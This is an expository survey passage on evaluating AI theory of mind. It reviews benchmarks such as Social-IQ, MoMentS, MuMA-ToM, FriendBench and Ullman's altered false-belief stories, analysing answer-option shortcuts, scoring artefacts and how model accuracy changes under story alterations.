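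Well before current models existed, researchers found that datasets about people contained shortcuts that let models answer without seeing the scene. Zellers and colleagues designed their movie-scene dataset, Visual Commonsense Reasoning, to guard against one kind of shortcut, but in 2021 Keren Ye and Adriana Kovashka showed that it contained another. Leading models favoured options that shared words with the question, and changing a few words in the options lowered scores considerably, even though the changes had little effect on meaning.

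The flaw in Social-IQ, a 2019 set of questions about videos of social situations, was cruder. Guo, Li and Haffari (2023), in *DeSIQ*, trained a small language model, T5-small, on the answer options alone, with no video and no question. It then chose the correct one of four options every time. To locate the clue, they swapped options between questions and tested the model again:

| Change to the options | T5-small (%) |
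|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Wrong options replaced by wrong options from other questions | 99.97 |
| Correct option replaced by the correct answer to another question | 100 |
| Wrong options replaced by correct answers to other questions | 25.03 |
| Correct option replaced by a wrong option from another question | 23.76 |

In the third row, the "correct" option no longer answers the question, yet the model still picks it. It had learned to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones by how they are written. When all the options came from the same group, its accuracy fell to chance. The second version of the dataset, with almost entirely new questions, was better, but the model still scored 63.35% on it.

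To make DeSIQ, the repaired version, Guo and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, much as Zellers and colleagues had done. Given only the options, T5-small dropped to 34.15% when the borrowed answers came from other videos, and to 28.07% on the repaired second version. They call the result unbiased and report scores close to chance even when the model also gets the question.

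That last claim holds only for one way of building the model, in which the network processes the question and each option separately and so can't easily detect whether they fit together. When the network read them as one sequence, it scored 62.43% without any video, and a variant first trained on social norms reached 72.91%. These scores are probably possible because a borrowed answer often doesn't suit the question. For example, "because he forgot her birthday" can't answer how the woman at the door feels. Borrowing answers from the same video, which more often mention the same people, left the score almost unchanged at 62.47%. With these options, adding the video lowered the score to 56.61%.

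Wrong options written for a question may differ in style from the correct one, while options borrowed from other questions may be irrelevant, and it is hard to avoid both problems. T5-small had trained on thousands of questions from the dataset, so it could learn the writers' habits. Qwen scored 64% on PsycheMME without such training, guessing from general knowledge, so a model trained to exploit that benchmark might guess even better.

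### Short films with and without the picture

A third remedy is to test the options while people are still writing them. Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for *MoMentS*, a benchmark of 2,335 questions about 168 short films that covers the seven ATOMS abilities, including intentions and percepts. Whenever an annotator proposed three wrong options, a language model given no information about the film answered the question six times, with the options in a new order each time. If it chose the correct option at least five times, the software flagged the set of options as biased.

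A random guesser would almost never trigger the flag (19 times in 4,096), but the filter also misses many questions that can often be answered without the scene. If each try has a two-thirds chance of success and the tries are independent, the filter misses the question about 65% of the time. It therefore removes the questions that are easiest to answer blind, but does not reduce blind accuracy to chance.

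Villa-Cueva and colleagues then compared models given only the dialogue with models also given the visuals. The material covered either just the relevant scene or the whole film up to that point. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

| Model | Scene: dialogue (%) | Scene: with picture (%) | Film so far: dialogue (%) | Film so far: with picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 62.1 | 67.7 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
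| InternVL2.5 78B | 52.2 | 61.5 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 7B | 38.4 | 44.3 | 41.3 | 38.1 |

Across six such models, adding the picture raised scores by about 6 points for the scene and about 2 points for the film so far. Part of this difference may come from how sparsely the video was sampled. The models got 64 frames in both conditions, but the average scene lasts 42 seconds and the average film so far lasts 388. They therefore saw a frame every two thirds of a second for the scene but only every six seconds for the film so far, a gap long enough to miss a glance or a raised hand.

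Villa-Cueva and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on text and make poor use of the picture. The second claim is harder to establish, because people took the test only with both picture and sound, averaging 86.3% on a sample of 100 questions. Without their score on dialogue alone, we can't tell how much the picture should help.

If models neglect the picture, a prompt that makes them describe it first should help. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried a three-stage prompt in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)*. The model first lists what is directly visible, such as postures and who is facing whom, then works out what kind of situation the picture shows, and finally judges which answer fits best given social conventions. On *MoMentS*, the prompt raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy by 6.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 (−0.4) and lowered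 a small Qwen model's accuracy by 7.8 points. The paper reports an average gain of 4.6 points, but the average across the nine models in its results table is only about 0.9.

Describing the scene doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Another prompt, which made models first list objects, their attributes and how they relate, changed most scores by less than two points. The usual instruction to think step by step lowered scores for seven of the nine models.

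The three-stage prompt worked better on VAGUE, a test in which someone makes an ambiguous remark and only the image reveals what they mean. In one example, a person asks someone who is busy drinking whether he plans to set a record for not speaking. All nine models improved, by 1.8 to 14.4 points. This fits the idea that examining the image carefully helps mainly when the text doesn't settle the answer, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

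### Splitting the evidence between text and video

Benchmark designers can also deliberately make the text insufficient to answer the questions. *MMToM-QA* (2024), an early test with both text and video, presents one person doing household tasks. Its creators tested people with the text alone, the video alone and both. According to *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the text and the video each covered every aspect of the activity, so it was hard to tell what information a model had taken from each. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) still criticized multimodal theory-of-mind benchmarks for relying largely on text.

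Shi and colleagues therefore split each event between text and video. Their 900 questions concern 225 simulated scenes with two people in a home. In some scenes, the text contains a conversation and the video shows the resulting actions. In one, Kevin asks for a magazine and Jessica sends him to a bedroom cabinet, but the magazine isn't there. The question is whether Jessica, if she knows what is in the cabinet, is trying to help him, trying to hinder him, or indifferent. Her directions could be honest judging from the text alone, and the video alone doesn't show who sent him to the cabinet. In scenes without conversation, the text describes half of the event and the video shows the rest. For example, the text describes David putting a book on a desk, and the video shows Sarah moving it to a coffee table.

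Every question also states an assumption, such as "if Jessica knows", because behaviour alone rarely shows a person's motive. Jessica might be lying, or she might be trying to help but be mistaken. Specifying what she knows makes one answer clearly the most likely.

| | Beliefs (%) | Helping or hindering (%) | Beliefs about another's goal (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
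| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Llava 1.6 34B | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 | 52.8 |

With three options, chance is 33%. Most of these 2024 models could work out a belief if the question assumed that the speaker was helping, but failed if it assumed she was hindering. Shi and colleagues balanced cooperative and hostile behaviour in the answers, so a model that always answered "help" would have got about half of the second column right, more than any general-purpose model they tested.

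Poor eyesight explains little of GPT-4o's result. When Shi and colleagues gave it a correct list of the actions, its score rose only from 50.6% to 53.2%. A method of their own did much better by turning the problem around. It treats each option as a hypothesis *H* about what the person believes and wants, and asks GPT-4o how likely the person would be to act and speak as she did if *H* were true:

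P(*H* | behaviour) ∝ P(*H*) × ∏ₜ P(action *t* | earlier events, *H*) × P(remark *t* | earlier events, *H*)

If Jessica knows the magazine isn't in the cabinet and wants to help Kevin, she is unlikely to send him there, so that hypothesis is rejected. The method reached 76.6%, compared with 55.3% without this calculation. GPT-4o was apparently much better at predicting what a liar would say than at recognising a lie.

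The main comparison includes no run with one channel withheld, so it is less certain than the design suggests that the split works as intended. A question's assumption may itself be a clue. If a question asks where somebody "trying to hinder" John would *least* expect the beer to be, a model might do well by naming whatever place that person mentioned, without watching the video.

### Good at motives, bad at viewpoints

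Some tests with still images reverse the usual gap between questions about visible facts and questions about minds, at least if perception means what another person sees. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 37 models on two sets of pictures in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See*. One set had 100 ambiguous social scenes with questions about intentions. The other had 241 items adapted from Jean Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child chooses the photograph that shows how a miniature landscape looks from someone else's position. The adapted items used groups of cans instead of mountains and a doll instead of the other person.

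All 37 models beat chance (25%) on intentions, but none beat chance (29%) on the doll's view. Across models, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.03. GPT-4o scored close to people on intentions but worse than most other models on viewpoints. Larger models tended to do better on intentions but not on viewpoints.

Gao and colleagues argue that the models could see the cans. If they couldn't, they would have guessed and scored around 29%, but they scored significantly lower. A model that consistently chooses the view from the camera would score this low, as would a four-year-old who picks the photograph matching what she sees.

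The high scores on intentions are harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues note that it may be possible to infer people's intentions from context, using learned associations between surroundings and actions, without imagining oneself in their place. On that account, the models answer the mental-state questions by matching patterns but have no pattern to match on the viewpoint questions. The pictures also differ. The intention questions use everyday scenes, which are common in the images models learn from, unlike the dolls facing cans in the viewpoint questions.

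Later work deals with some of this. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) published a further version of the study under the same title and again concluded that larger models are no better at viewpoints, but this is not an independent replication. Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Through Their Eyes*, built two other sets of images and tested 12 models. All did markedly worse when they had to take someone's perspective, and skill at detecting objects did not reliably predict skill at perspective-taking. *Beyond Recognition* (2025) uses the same images for open-ended questions about a scene's contents, its spatial layout and a figure's view of it. Models sometimes identified correctly which way the figure was facing but were wrong about what it could see.

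These results fit the low scores that Tong and colleagues found on written "percept" tasks. The models' weak point is working out how a scene looks from another place, not seeing what is in the picture, so the results don't show that models understand minds better than they see. For a person, working out another viewpoint is as much a matter of geometry as of psychology.

### Friends or strangers

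One way to keep the words from giving away the answer is to have everyone talk about the same thing. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 96 twenty-second clips in which two people discuss a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Half the pairs already knew each other and half had just met, and the task is to tell which. Familiarity is not a mental state, but the correct answers are a matter of record.

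About 90 people judged the clips in each of three forms (transcript, sound, or video with sound), and each person rated a third of the clips. The researchers compared their majority verdicts with those of 26 models. Nine models were given transcripts, twelve audio and five video.

| | Familiar pairs correct (%) | Strangers correct (%) | All correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript: people's majority | 59.6 | 42.6 | 51.0 |
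| Transcript: best model | 20.8 | 91.7 | 56.2 |
| Sound: people's majority | 64.6 | 62.5 | 63.5 |
| Sound: best model | 39.6 | 93.8 | 66.7 |
| Video: people's majority | 70.2 | 74.5 | 71.9 |
| Video: best model | 41.7 | 91.7 | 66.7 |

As intended, neither people nor models did reliably better than chance from the transcript. In each of the three forms, the difference in overall accuracy between people and the best model could easily be due to chance. With only 96 clips, though, the best video model's true accuracy could be from about 57% to 75%, so the test can't show that people and the best model are equally accurate. Only three of the 26 models, all from Google, were individually better than chance.

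The two middle columns matter more than the last one. The best models answered "strangers" most of the time, while people divided their answers fairly evenly. Psychologists separate such a leaning from the ability to tell the cases apart. Let *H* be the share of familiar pairs that somebody calls familiar, *F* the share of strangers that she calls familiar, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve:

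d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  c = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a positive c means a leaning towards "strangers". In the video condition, the majority of people had a d′ of 1.16 and a c of 0.06, while the best model had a d′ of 1.12 and a c of 0.77. With the same d′ and no leaning, the model's accuracy should be about 71%, nearly the same as people's. This calculation assumes a normal curve, which is reasonable. On this reading, the model perceives about as much as the crowd but needs stronger evidence to answer "familiar".

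Girard and colleagues doubt that the models have learned that most pairs of people are strangers, because the models differ so much in which answer they favor. Among the models that processed audio, one chose "familiar" for every pair, and another chose "strangers" for every pair it judged.

People also did better when they could see the pair as well as hear them, with an average individual scoring about 57% from sound alone and 61% from video. The best model's accuracy was 66.7% both times. Of the three model families tested both ways, one improved with the picture and two got worse. This agrees with what Villa-Cueva and colleagues suspected about films, and here a human comparison supports it, though three families and 96 clips are a weak basis for a general conclusion.

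### One correct option or several

Even when models can't answer a test's questions without seeing the scene, the answer format can change how well they appear to do. Wei, Ni and colleagues generated about 65,000 questions from 30 feature films for *MovieGraph-ToM* (2026). The model gets a section of the script and up to five frames. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten models, was right on 96.4% of the questions with one correct option and 70.8% of those with several. Wei and colleagues call this gap a "multiple-choice pitfall" and take it as a sign that models match surface meaning and choose well-made wrong options.

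The difficulty of the second format depends on the scoring, which Wei and colleagues describe only in an appendix. If an answer counts only when it matches the key exactly, as on PsycheMME, and each question has four options, the model has to judge all four correctly. A model that is right 92% of the time on each option, independently, will get 0.92⁴ ≈ 72% of the questions right, slightly more than Gemini did.

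The same model would score very well on the other format, where it only has to pick the most plausible option. Suppose its impressions of plausibility are normally distributed, with equal spread for right and wrong options. If it judges individual options with 92% accuracy, it will pick the one correct option from four about 94% of the time. The same level of skill can therefore produce scores of 94% and 72%, so Gemini's drop can be explained without assuming a special weakness.

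GPT-4o mini is an exception. It fell from 93.8% on questions with one correct option to 35.4% on questions with several. The lower score corresponds to 77% accuracy on each option, which by the same calculation should give about 70% when only one option is correct. Perhaps the model tends to stop after selecting one or two options, or the wrong options in the second format are harder. LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored 26.9% on questions with several correct options, which Wei and colleagues describe as near chance. That is near the chance of picking one option out of four, but there are eleven ways to choose two or more options from four, so if the whole set has to match, a random guess is right only 9% of the time.

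Open questions have a scoring problem too. No model averaged 0.7, the threshold for a correct answer, and Wei and colleagues conclude that models recognise answers much better than they produce them. But 30% of the score measures how closely the wording follows the reference answer. An answer that the AI judge rates at 0.9 gets only 0.675 if its wording overlap is 0.15, about what the best models averaged.

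Wei and colleagues also argue that their method forces genuine inference, because models never see the map of mental states and causes from which the questions came. Hiding the map stops models from copying it, but they could still guess correctly from the wording of the options. Gemini 2.5 Pro also proposed the first version of the map. Other models checked its proposals, and experts or a specially trained model settled disagreements, but Gemini may still have had an advantage on questions based on its own interpretation of the films.

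Gemini scored 92.9% on theory of mind and 91.8% on behaviour, and six of the ten models scored higher on theory of mind. Most of the behaviour questions are application questions that ask what somebody will do next, so these scores don't show that mental-state questions are as easy as perception questions. Models may find these application questions easier than SimpleToM's because a film script usually contains plenty of hints about what will happen.

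## Changing the story so that the shortcut fails

Besides withholding a story to see whether a model can answer without it, evaluators can change the story to see whether the answer depends on the right details. Suppose the jar Daniel puts the keys in is clear glass, and Nora sees it on the kitchen table when she comes back. Almost every word of the story stays the same, but she now knows where the keys are, so the right answer changes from the drawer to the jar. A model that relies on how such stories usually go will still answer "the drawer".

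An altered item is informative only together with its original, because a model that always names the place where the object really is would get the glass-jar version right and the original wrong. False-belief items need matched true-belief items for the same reason.

### Kosinski's stories and Ullman's changes

The best-known dispute over such items began in 2023, when Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted a paper reporting that language models could pass false-belief tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories so that models could not have memorised them. In the first version of the paper, GPT-3.5 matched nine-year-old children. In the version published in *PNAS* in 2024, GPT-4, a stronger model, matched only six-year-olds, probably because the test had become stricter.

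The stricter test adds matched controls to each false-belief story. Nickel, Schrewe and Flek (2024) also used it in *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. In one control the character's belief is true, in another somebody tells the character the truth, and in a third the character can see the truth directly. Each of the four versions is repeated with the two objects swapped, and each comes with a question about the facts and a question about the belief, which makes 16 questions. A story counts as solved only if the model answers all 16 correctly, which a random guesser would do once in 65,536 tries. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*. They accepted that the control trials were there to exclude simple heuristics, but asked for further tests to exclude associative learning, as researchers on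 animal minds do.

Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist and one of the three authors of the paper on re-evaluating theory of mind discussed earlier, took Kosinski's original stories and changed them. His results are in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). One of the changes works like this:

1. In the original, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before. She finds it, can't see what is inside, and reads the label.
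2. The model has to complete a sentence about what Sam believes the bag is full of. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%, which is right.
3. Ullman removed the statement that Sam can't see inside and added that the bag is transparent plastic, so its contents are visible. The wrong label stays, and Sam still reads it.
4. The right answer is now "popcorn", because Sam can see it.
5. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

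A second sentence says that Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and the model has to say what she loves eating. GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, by 58% to 36%. Its answers therefore implied that Sam knew about the popcorn in one question but not in the other, which would be odd if both came from a single inference about what she knew. An earlier version of the paper had reported a wrong answer to this question too. Ullman traced the difference to an extra space before one sentence of the story, which was enough to make "chocolate" the more likely answer.

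The other seven changes had similar results. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table gives the probability of the original story's correct answer, which is wrong in the altered versions.

| Version of the story | What the character believes (%) | Second question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Popcorn bag, original** | 99 | 82 |
| The bag is transparent | 95 | 36 |
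| Sam cannot read | 98 | 78 |
| A friend she believes has told her about the popcorn | 97 | 81 |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87 | 63 |
| **Cat and basket, original** | 98 | 98 |
| Both containers are transparent | 94 | 90 |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | 97 | 74 |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97 | 94 |
| The questions are about Mark, who moved it | 99 | 54 |

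The second question about the cat is where the character will look for it, which children treat much like the question about belief. In every version, GPT-3.5 gave the same place the highest probability for both questions, but sometimes by very different margins. It gave the basket almost all the probability for where Mark *thinks* the cat is, but the probabilities for where he will *look* were close to an even split.

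Not every change leaves the question with a clear correct answer. If Sam can't read, she has no idea what is in the bag, so neither "chocolate" nor "popcorn" is right. For that version, Ullman claims only that she shouldn't believe the bag contains chocolate.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should report that it has learned to multiply with over 99% success. That seems right when the machine fails because it lacks the ability being tested. But a person who understands multiplication can also get 213 × 261 wrong by losing track of a carried digit. Similarly, a model that understands belief could fail at another step, such as working out what is visible.

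### Better on the old stories, worse on the new ones

Ullman tested one model on a handful of examples. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) extended the test to 15 models and six tasks, and found no model that did well on all of them. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's subtle hints. The best score on short descriptions of two triangles and a circle interacting was 96%. On stories in which somebody says something tactless without realising it, the best models did worse than a rule that always gives the most frequent answer, and GPT-4 got 27%. Models tended to do better on older tests, perhaps because those tests are easier or because models have had more chances to train on them.

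For one of the six tasks, they wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories. On the original stories about moved objects, GPT-4 got 97.5% right. When somebody told the character about the move, it got 83.3%. When the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them, it got 0%. Guessing would get about half of these right, so GPT-4 was consistently giving the answer that was correct for the original story.

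An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% on the transparent containers and 71.4% on the change from "in" to "on". Newer models therefore did better on the familiar stories but worse on these variants, as one would expect if they had learned the usual ending more thoroughly. However, the older model's higher scores don't necessarily mean it understood more. The right answer to all four kinds of altered story is the object's real location, so a model that often just names that location will score well on the altered stories and badly on the originals. Consistent with this, text-davinci-002 did worse than GPT-4 on the originals.

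Shapira and colleagues also added true-belief versions of the popcorn type, in which the label is correct, and most models did well on these. That doesn't rule out a shortcut, because "say what is on the label" gives the right answer about what Sam believes whether or not the label is correct. It fails only when Sam has another source of information.

They offer two explanations that do not involve reasoning about minds. People rarely write stories in which somebody looks at a clear bag of popcorn and correctly concludes it contains popcorn, so a model trained on human writing may lean towards the more surprising continuation. Companies also train models to be helpful, which may lead a model to assume every detail matters, including the false label. The second explanation resembles the one Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür favoured for children's mistakes on true-belief questions.

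### From seeing the contents to knowing them

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) tried to find which inference models fail to make on altered items. Their method, SCALPEL, adds one unstated inference at a time to the story. If a model's score jumps when the story states an inference, the model was probably not making that inference by itself.

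In one example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label, and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers used 14 such stories and ran each version 20 times.

| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| The container is "see-through" | 18.6 | 20.0 |
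| Anyone can see inside it | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.9 | 36.1 |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54.3 | 89.6 |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27.1 |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 55.7 |

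Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looks at the container roughly doubled the scores but left them below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4's score reached nearly 90% only when the story said that she recognises the contents. The last two rows are controls that add a sentence of about the same length, and the last one also mentions something going on in Anna's mind, so neither the extra text nor the mention of a mental state accounts for the whole improvement. The controls aren't perfect, because recognising the label gives the model another reason to answer "jam", and someone can visualise jam in a container of ice cream.

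This result counts against the simplest pattern-matching account, because GPT-4 abandoned the usual answer even though the story with "recognises what is inside" still has a misleading label and a character who reads it. It also fits Kosinski's finding that GPT-4 solved 90% of the ordinary stories of this type, controls included, since in some of those controls the character finds the container open. GPT-4 could use the fact that a character knew the contents, but it didn't infer this from the clear plastic.

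GPT-4 may still have failed to reason about beliefs. Pi and colleagues describe the missing step as a common-sense inference, from seeing a transparent container to recognising what is in it. But a character who recognises ice cream knows that it is ice cream, so the sentence that helps the model answer correctly comes close to stating her mental state. SimpleToM's reminder about what a character was aware of helped in much the same way. In the ice cream story, the model still has to connect the character's knowledge and delight with what she likes. The failure is therefore narrower than Ullman's examples suggest, but it is still part of inferring what a character believes from what she sees, which many of these benchmarks set out to test.

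### People fail some of these items too

Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone who has a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* by giving the altered stories to 757 people. GPT models did poorly, as in the earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Hardly anyone would conclude that these people lack a theory of mind, so a model's failure on the same items is weak evidence that it lacks one. Strachan and colleagues point out that the changes also alter the physical situation, so both people and models may have stuck to the familiar script or not considered what transparency implies.

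The altered stories were a side study. The main study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 70B with people on five kinds of test. Each model took each test in 15 separate sessions. All three models did about as well as people on false beliefs, including on new stories written for the study. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and Strange Stories, but worse on faux pas, which are remarks that the speaker doesn't realise will hurt someone. Llama-2 70B, otherwise the weakest model, did better than people on faux pas, with a perfect score in all but one session.

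In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful but said the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. Nearly all the GPT models' errors were of this kind, and only two of 349 responses said the speaker knew.

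The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might identify several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might rank one as most likely but be too cautious to commit to it. To test these, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, which supports the third explanation. Such caution may also account for some of GPT-4's low score on the tactless remarks in Shapira and colleagues' study.

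The expected answer to the question about the speaker's knowledge is always no, so a model that assumes ignorance by default gets full marks. In a similar check, the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and Llama-2's lead turned out to be illusory, possibly because of such a bias. Changing the test therefore showed that GPT-4 had understood more than its score suggested, while Llama-2 had understood less.

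### Ten kinds of change

All of Ullman's changes add or remove something relevant to the answer, so a drop in the score could mean that models fail after any change to a familiar story, even an irrelevant one. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, an expanded version of the 2024 study. They wrote seven basic stories and altered them in up to ten ways, five of them from Ullman. The new alterations include an object that changes by itself (green mangoes ripen and turn red, but Charlie doesn't know that they do), a known trickster who gives misleading information, and extra details that don't affect the answer.

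Six open models answered directly and also after writing down what the character believed after each sentence. These are their average scores on the questions about a character's false belief in the basic stories, and on the corresponding questions in some of the altered ones:

| Change to the story | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 89.6 |
| Irrelevant details | 66.7 | 78.6 |
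| Question about another character | 71.5 | 77.1 |
| Object changes by itself | 55.7 | 43.6 |
| Transparent container | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| Untrustworthy informant | 36.1 | 61.1 |
| Label the character can't interpret | 35.4 | 27.1 |
| "On" instead of "in" | 32.9 | 24.2 |

Adding irrelevant details hardly affected the direct answers, but making containers transparent lowered the average score by 28 points, and changing "in" to "on" lowered it by 34. The models evidently had trouble with particular details, above all those that determine what a character can see, rather than with new text in general.

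Writing out the steps helped most with the unaltered stories and the untrustworthy informant. It lowered the average for four of the ten kinds of change by 8 to 12 points each, and barely helped with a fifth, transparent containers. Nickel and colleagues suspect that a detail from early in the story, such as that somebody can't read, loses influence as the model writes more steps. Each model answered only about 8 to 14 false-belief questions per kind of change, so a 10-point difference for a single model may come from one question.

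The paper reports a steep drop for all six models, but its table shows one for only four when the models answered directly. Vicuna 33B got 27.3% of the unaltered questions right and 69.2% of those with transparent containers. It seems to have favoured answers that matched the container's real contents, which are wrong in the first case and right in the second. Nickel and colleagues also credit a model with "limited robust" theory of mind if it scores above 50% on at least five of the ten kinds of change. With so few questions, coin tosses would earn this label about a third of the time.

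The stricter rule from Kosinski's test, that a model must answer all 16 questions about a story correctly, was too strict for the four models tested in the 2024 version. They answered 58% to 74% of individual questions correctly but solved at most 4.4% of the stories. Three of them solved none of the unaltered stories, so the rule could not show whether alterations lowered their scores.

These are mostly models from 2023 and early 2024. Nickel and colleagues left out models with built-in reasoning because they couldn't control the form of the steps. How a model is trained seems to matter. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of training models on theory-of-mind questions. It tests the trained models on stories with a minimal change that reverses the answer, such as "like" to "dislike". Models that learned from worked examples lost 17 and 14 percentage points in two tests.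 Models that learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer, lost 8 and 5. Most of the second group's remaining errors came from edits that had left the right answer ambiguous, and the loss shrank when the researchers removed those items.

### Models that reason before they answer

Ullman's stories have been freely available since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote new stories on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini, which all reason at length before answering, and also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off.

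In their version of the popcorn bag story, a see-through shoebox labeled "nike shoes" contains children's toys. All four reasoning models did well on it, and they mostly did well when the character couldn't read, had heard the truth from a friend, or had filled the box himself. Claude got full marks on all but two kinds of story with reasoning, and averaged 70% on the same questions without it. These models can therefore make the inference that GPT-4 missed in SCALPEL, at least when the story says, as this one does, that you can see what is inside.

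The two exceptions were again transparent containers and "on" instead of "in", both in stories about a moved object. Every model scored zero on these, except that GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent containers. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower *on* a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude's reasoning summary called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. It seems very much as if Claude recognised a type of story and supplied its usual ending. De Haan and colleagues think instead that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room, and that a model working from words needs several extra steps.

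Flaws in the test items may explain some of the failures. Readers are told that Adu enters the room but not that he looks around, and the story ends with the statement that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader could conclude that he still doesn't know where the flower is. In Ullman's version of the "on" story, John does look around the room, and GPT-3.5 still failed, so the ambiguity can't explain every failure of this kind. But de Haan and colleagues' test has only one story for each kind of change and no human scores, and people had trouble with half of Ullman's alterations.

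New stories also don't fully solve the problem of training data. A model trained on many discussions of Ullman's examples could learn that a transparent container signals a trick and that the usual answer is wrong, which would also help it with a story about a shoebox full of toys. Success on the rewritten items is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been in 2023. Failures are harder to explain by training data, because the paper that contains the transparent chest and the cat on the basket also contains the right answers.

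A larger set of results points to the same weakness. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from a 2025 paper by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues on a reworded version of ToMi, a set of template stories about moved objects. The reworded version includes both false-belief and true-belief questions.

| Model | False belief (%) | True belief (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 |
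| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |

GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, tended to answer according to the facts of the story, even when a character believed otherwise. Most of the reasoning models had the opposite tendency and often treated a character as mistaken when she wasn't. For o3-mini, more reasoning effort raised the false-belief score by 37 points and lowered the true-belief score by the same amount, so its average stayed at 64%. The larger o1 model improved on true beliefs with more effort, so longer reasoning doesn't always produce this trade-off. The wording of the questions may also contribute, as Jung and colleagues suspected when GPT-4o failed true-belief items that asked where somebody would look. Even so, o3-mini at high effort would have scored nearly perfectly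 on a test made up only of false-belief stories.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind. Some of the evidence fits this. Without reasoning, Claude said that a character who had filled a box with toys and written "nike shoes" on it would believe it contained shoes, but Claude corrected itself as soon as the researchers asked why.

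### The same picture with a different belief

Altered stories change the facts and leave the model to work out the belief. In *MindWorldBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead varied the mental state itself. The benchmark tests video generators, which turn a starting image and a written prompt into a short clip. Each of the 372 images comes with two prompts that differ in what the person pictured perceives, believes or wants. The prompts never mention an action, so the model has to work it out. If a man believes that an empty box contains something, the video should show him opening it.

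Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the clips on two measures. Intention accuracy is the share of clips in which the person does what the stated mental state implies. World-state maintenance is the share in which the scene still fits the facts afterwards (for example, an empty box stays empty). On 100 clips, Gemini agreed with the majority of ten human experts 92% of the time on the first measure and 89% on the second. The table shows five of the eleven generators.

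| Generator | Intention accuracy (%) | World-state maintenance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Kling V3 | 47.2 | 66.3 |
| Wan 2.6 | 39.0 | 59.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 23.0 | 68.3 |
| LTX 2.3 | 11.9 | 58.7 |

All eleven generators scored higher on preserving the scene than on choosing the action, though Veo's scores differed by only two points. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A clip in which the person just stands there can easily preserve the scene, but it gets no credit for intention. Li and colleagues accept that a clip without either of the expected actions doesn't prove that the model failed to reason. The model may also be unable to animate the action, or the prompt, which names no action, may not have indicated that one was expected.

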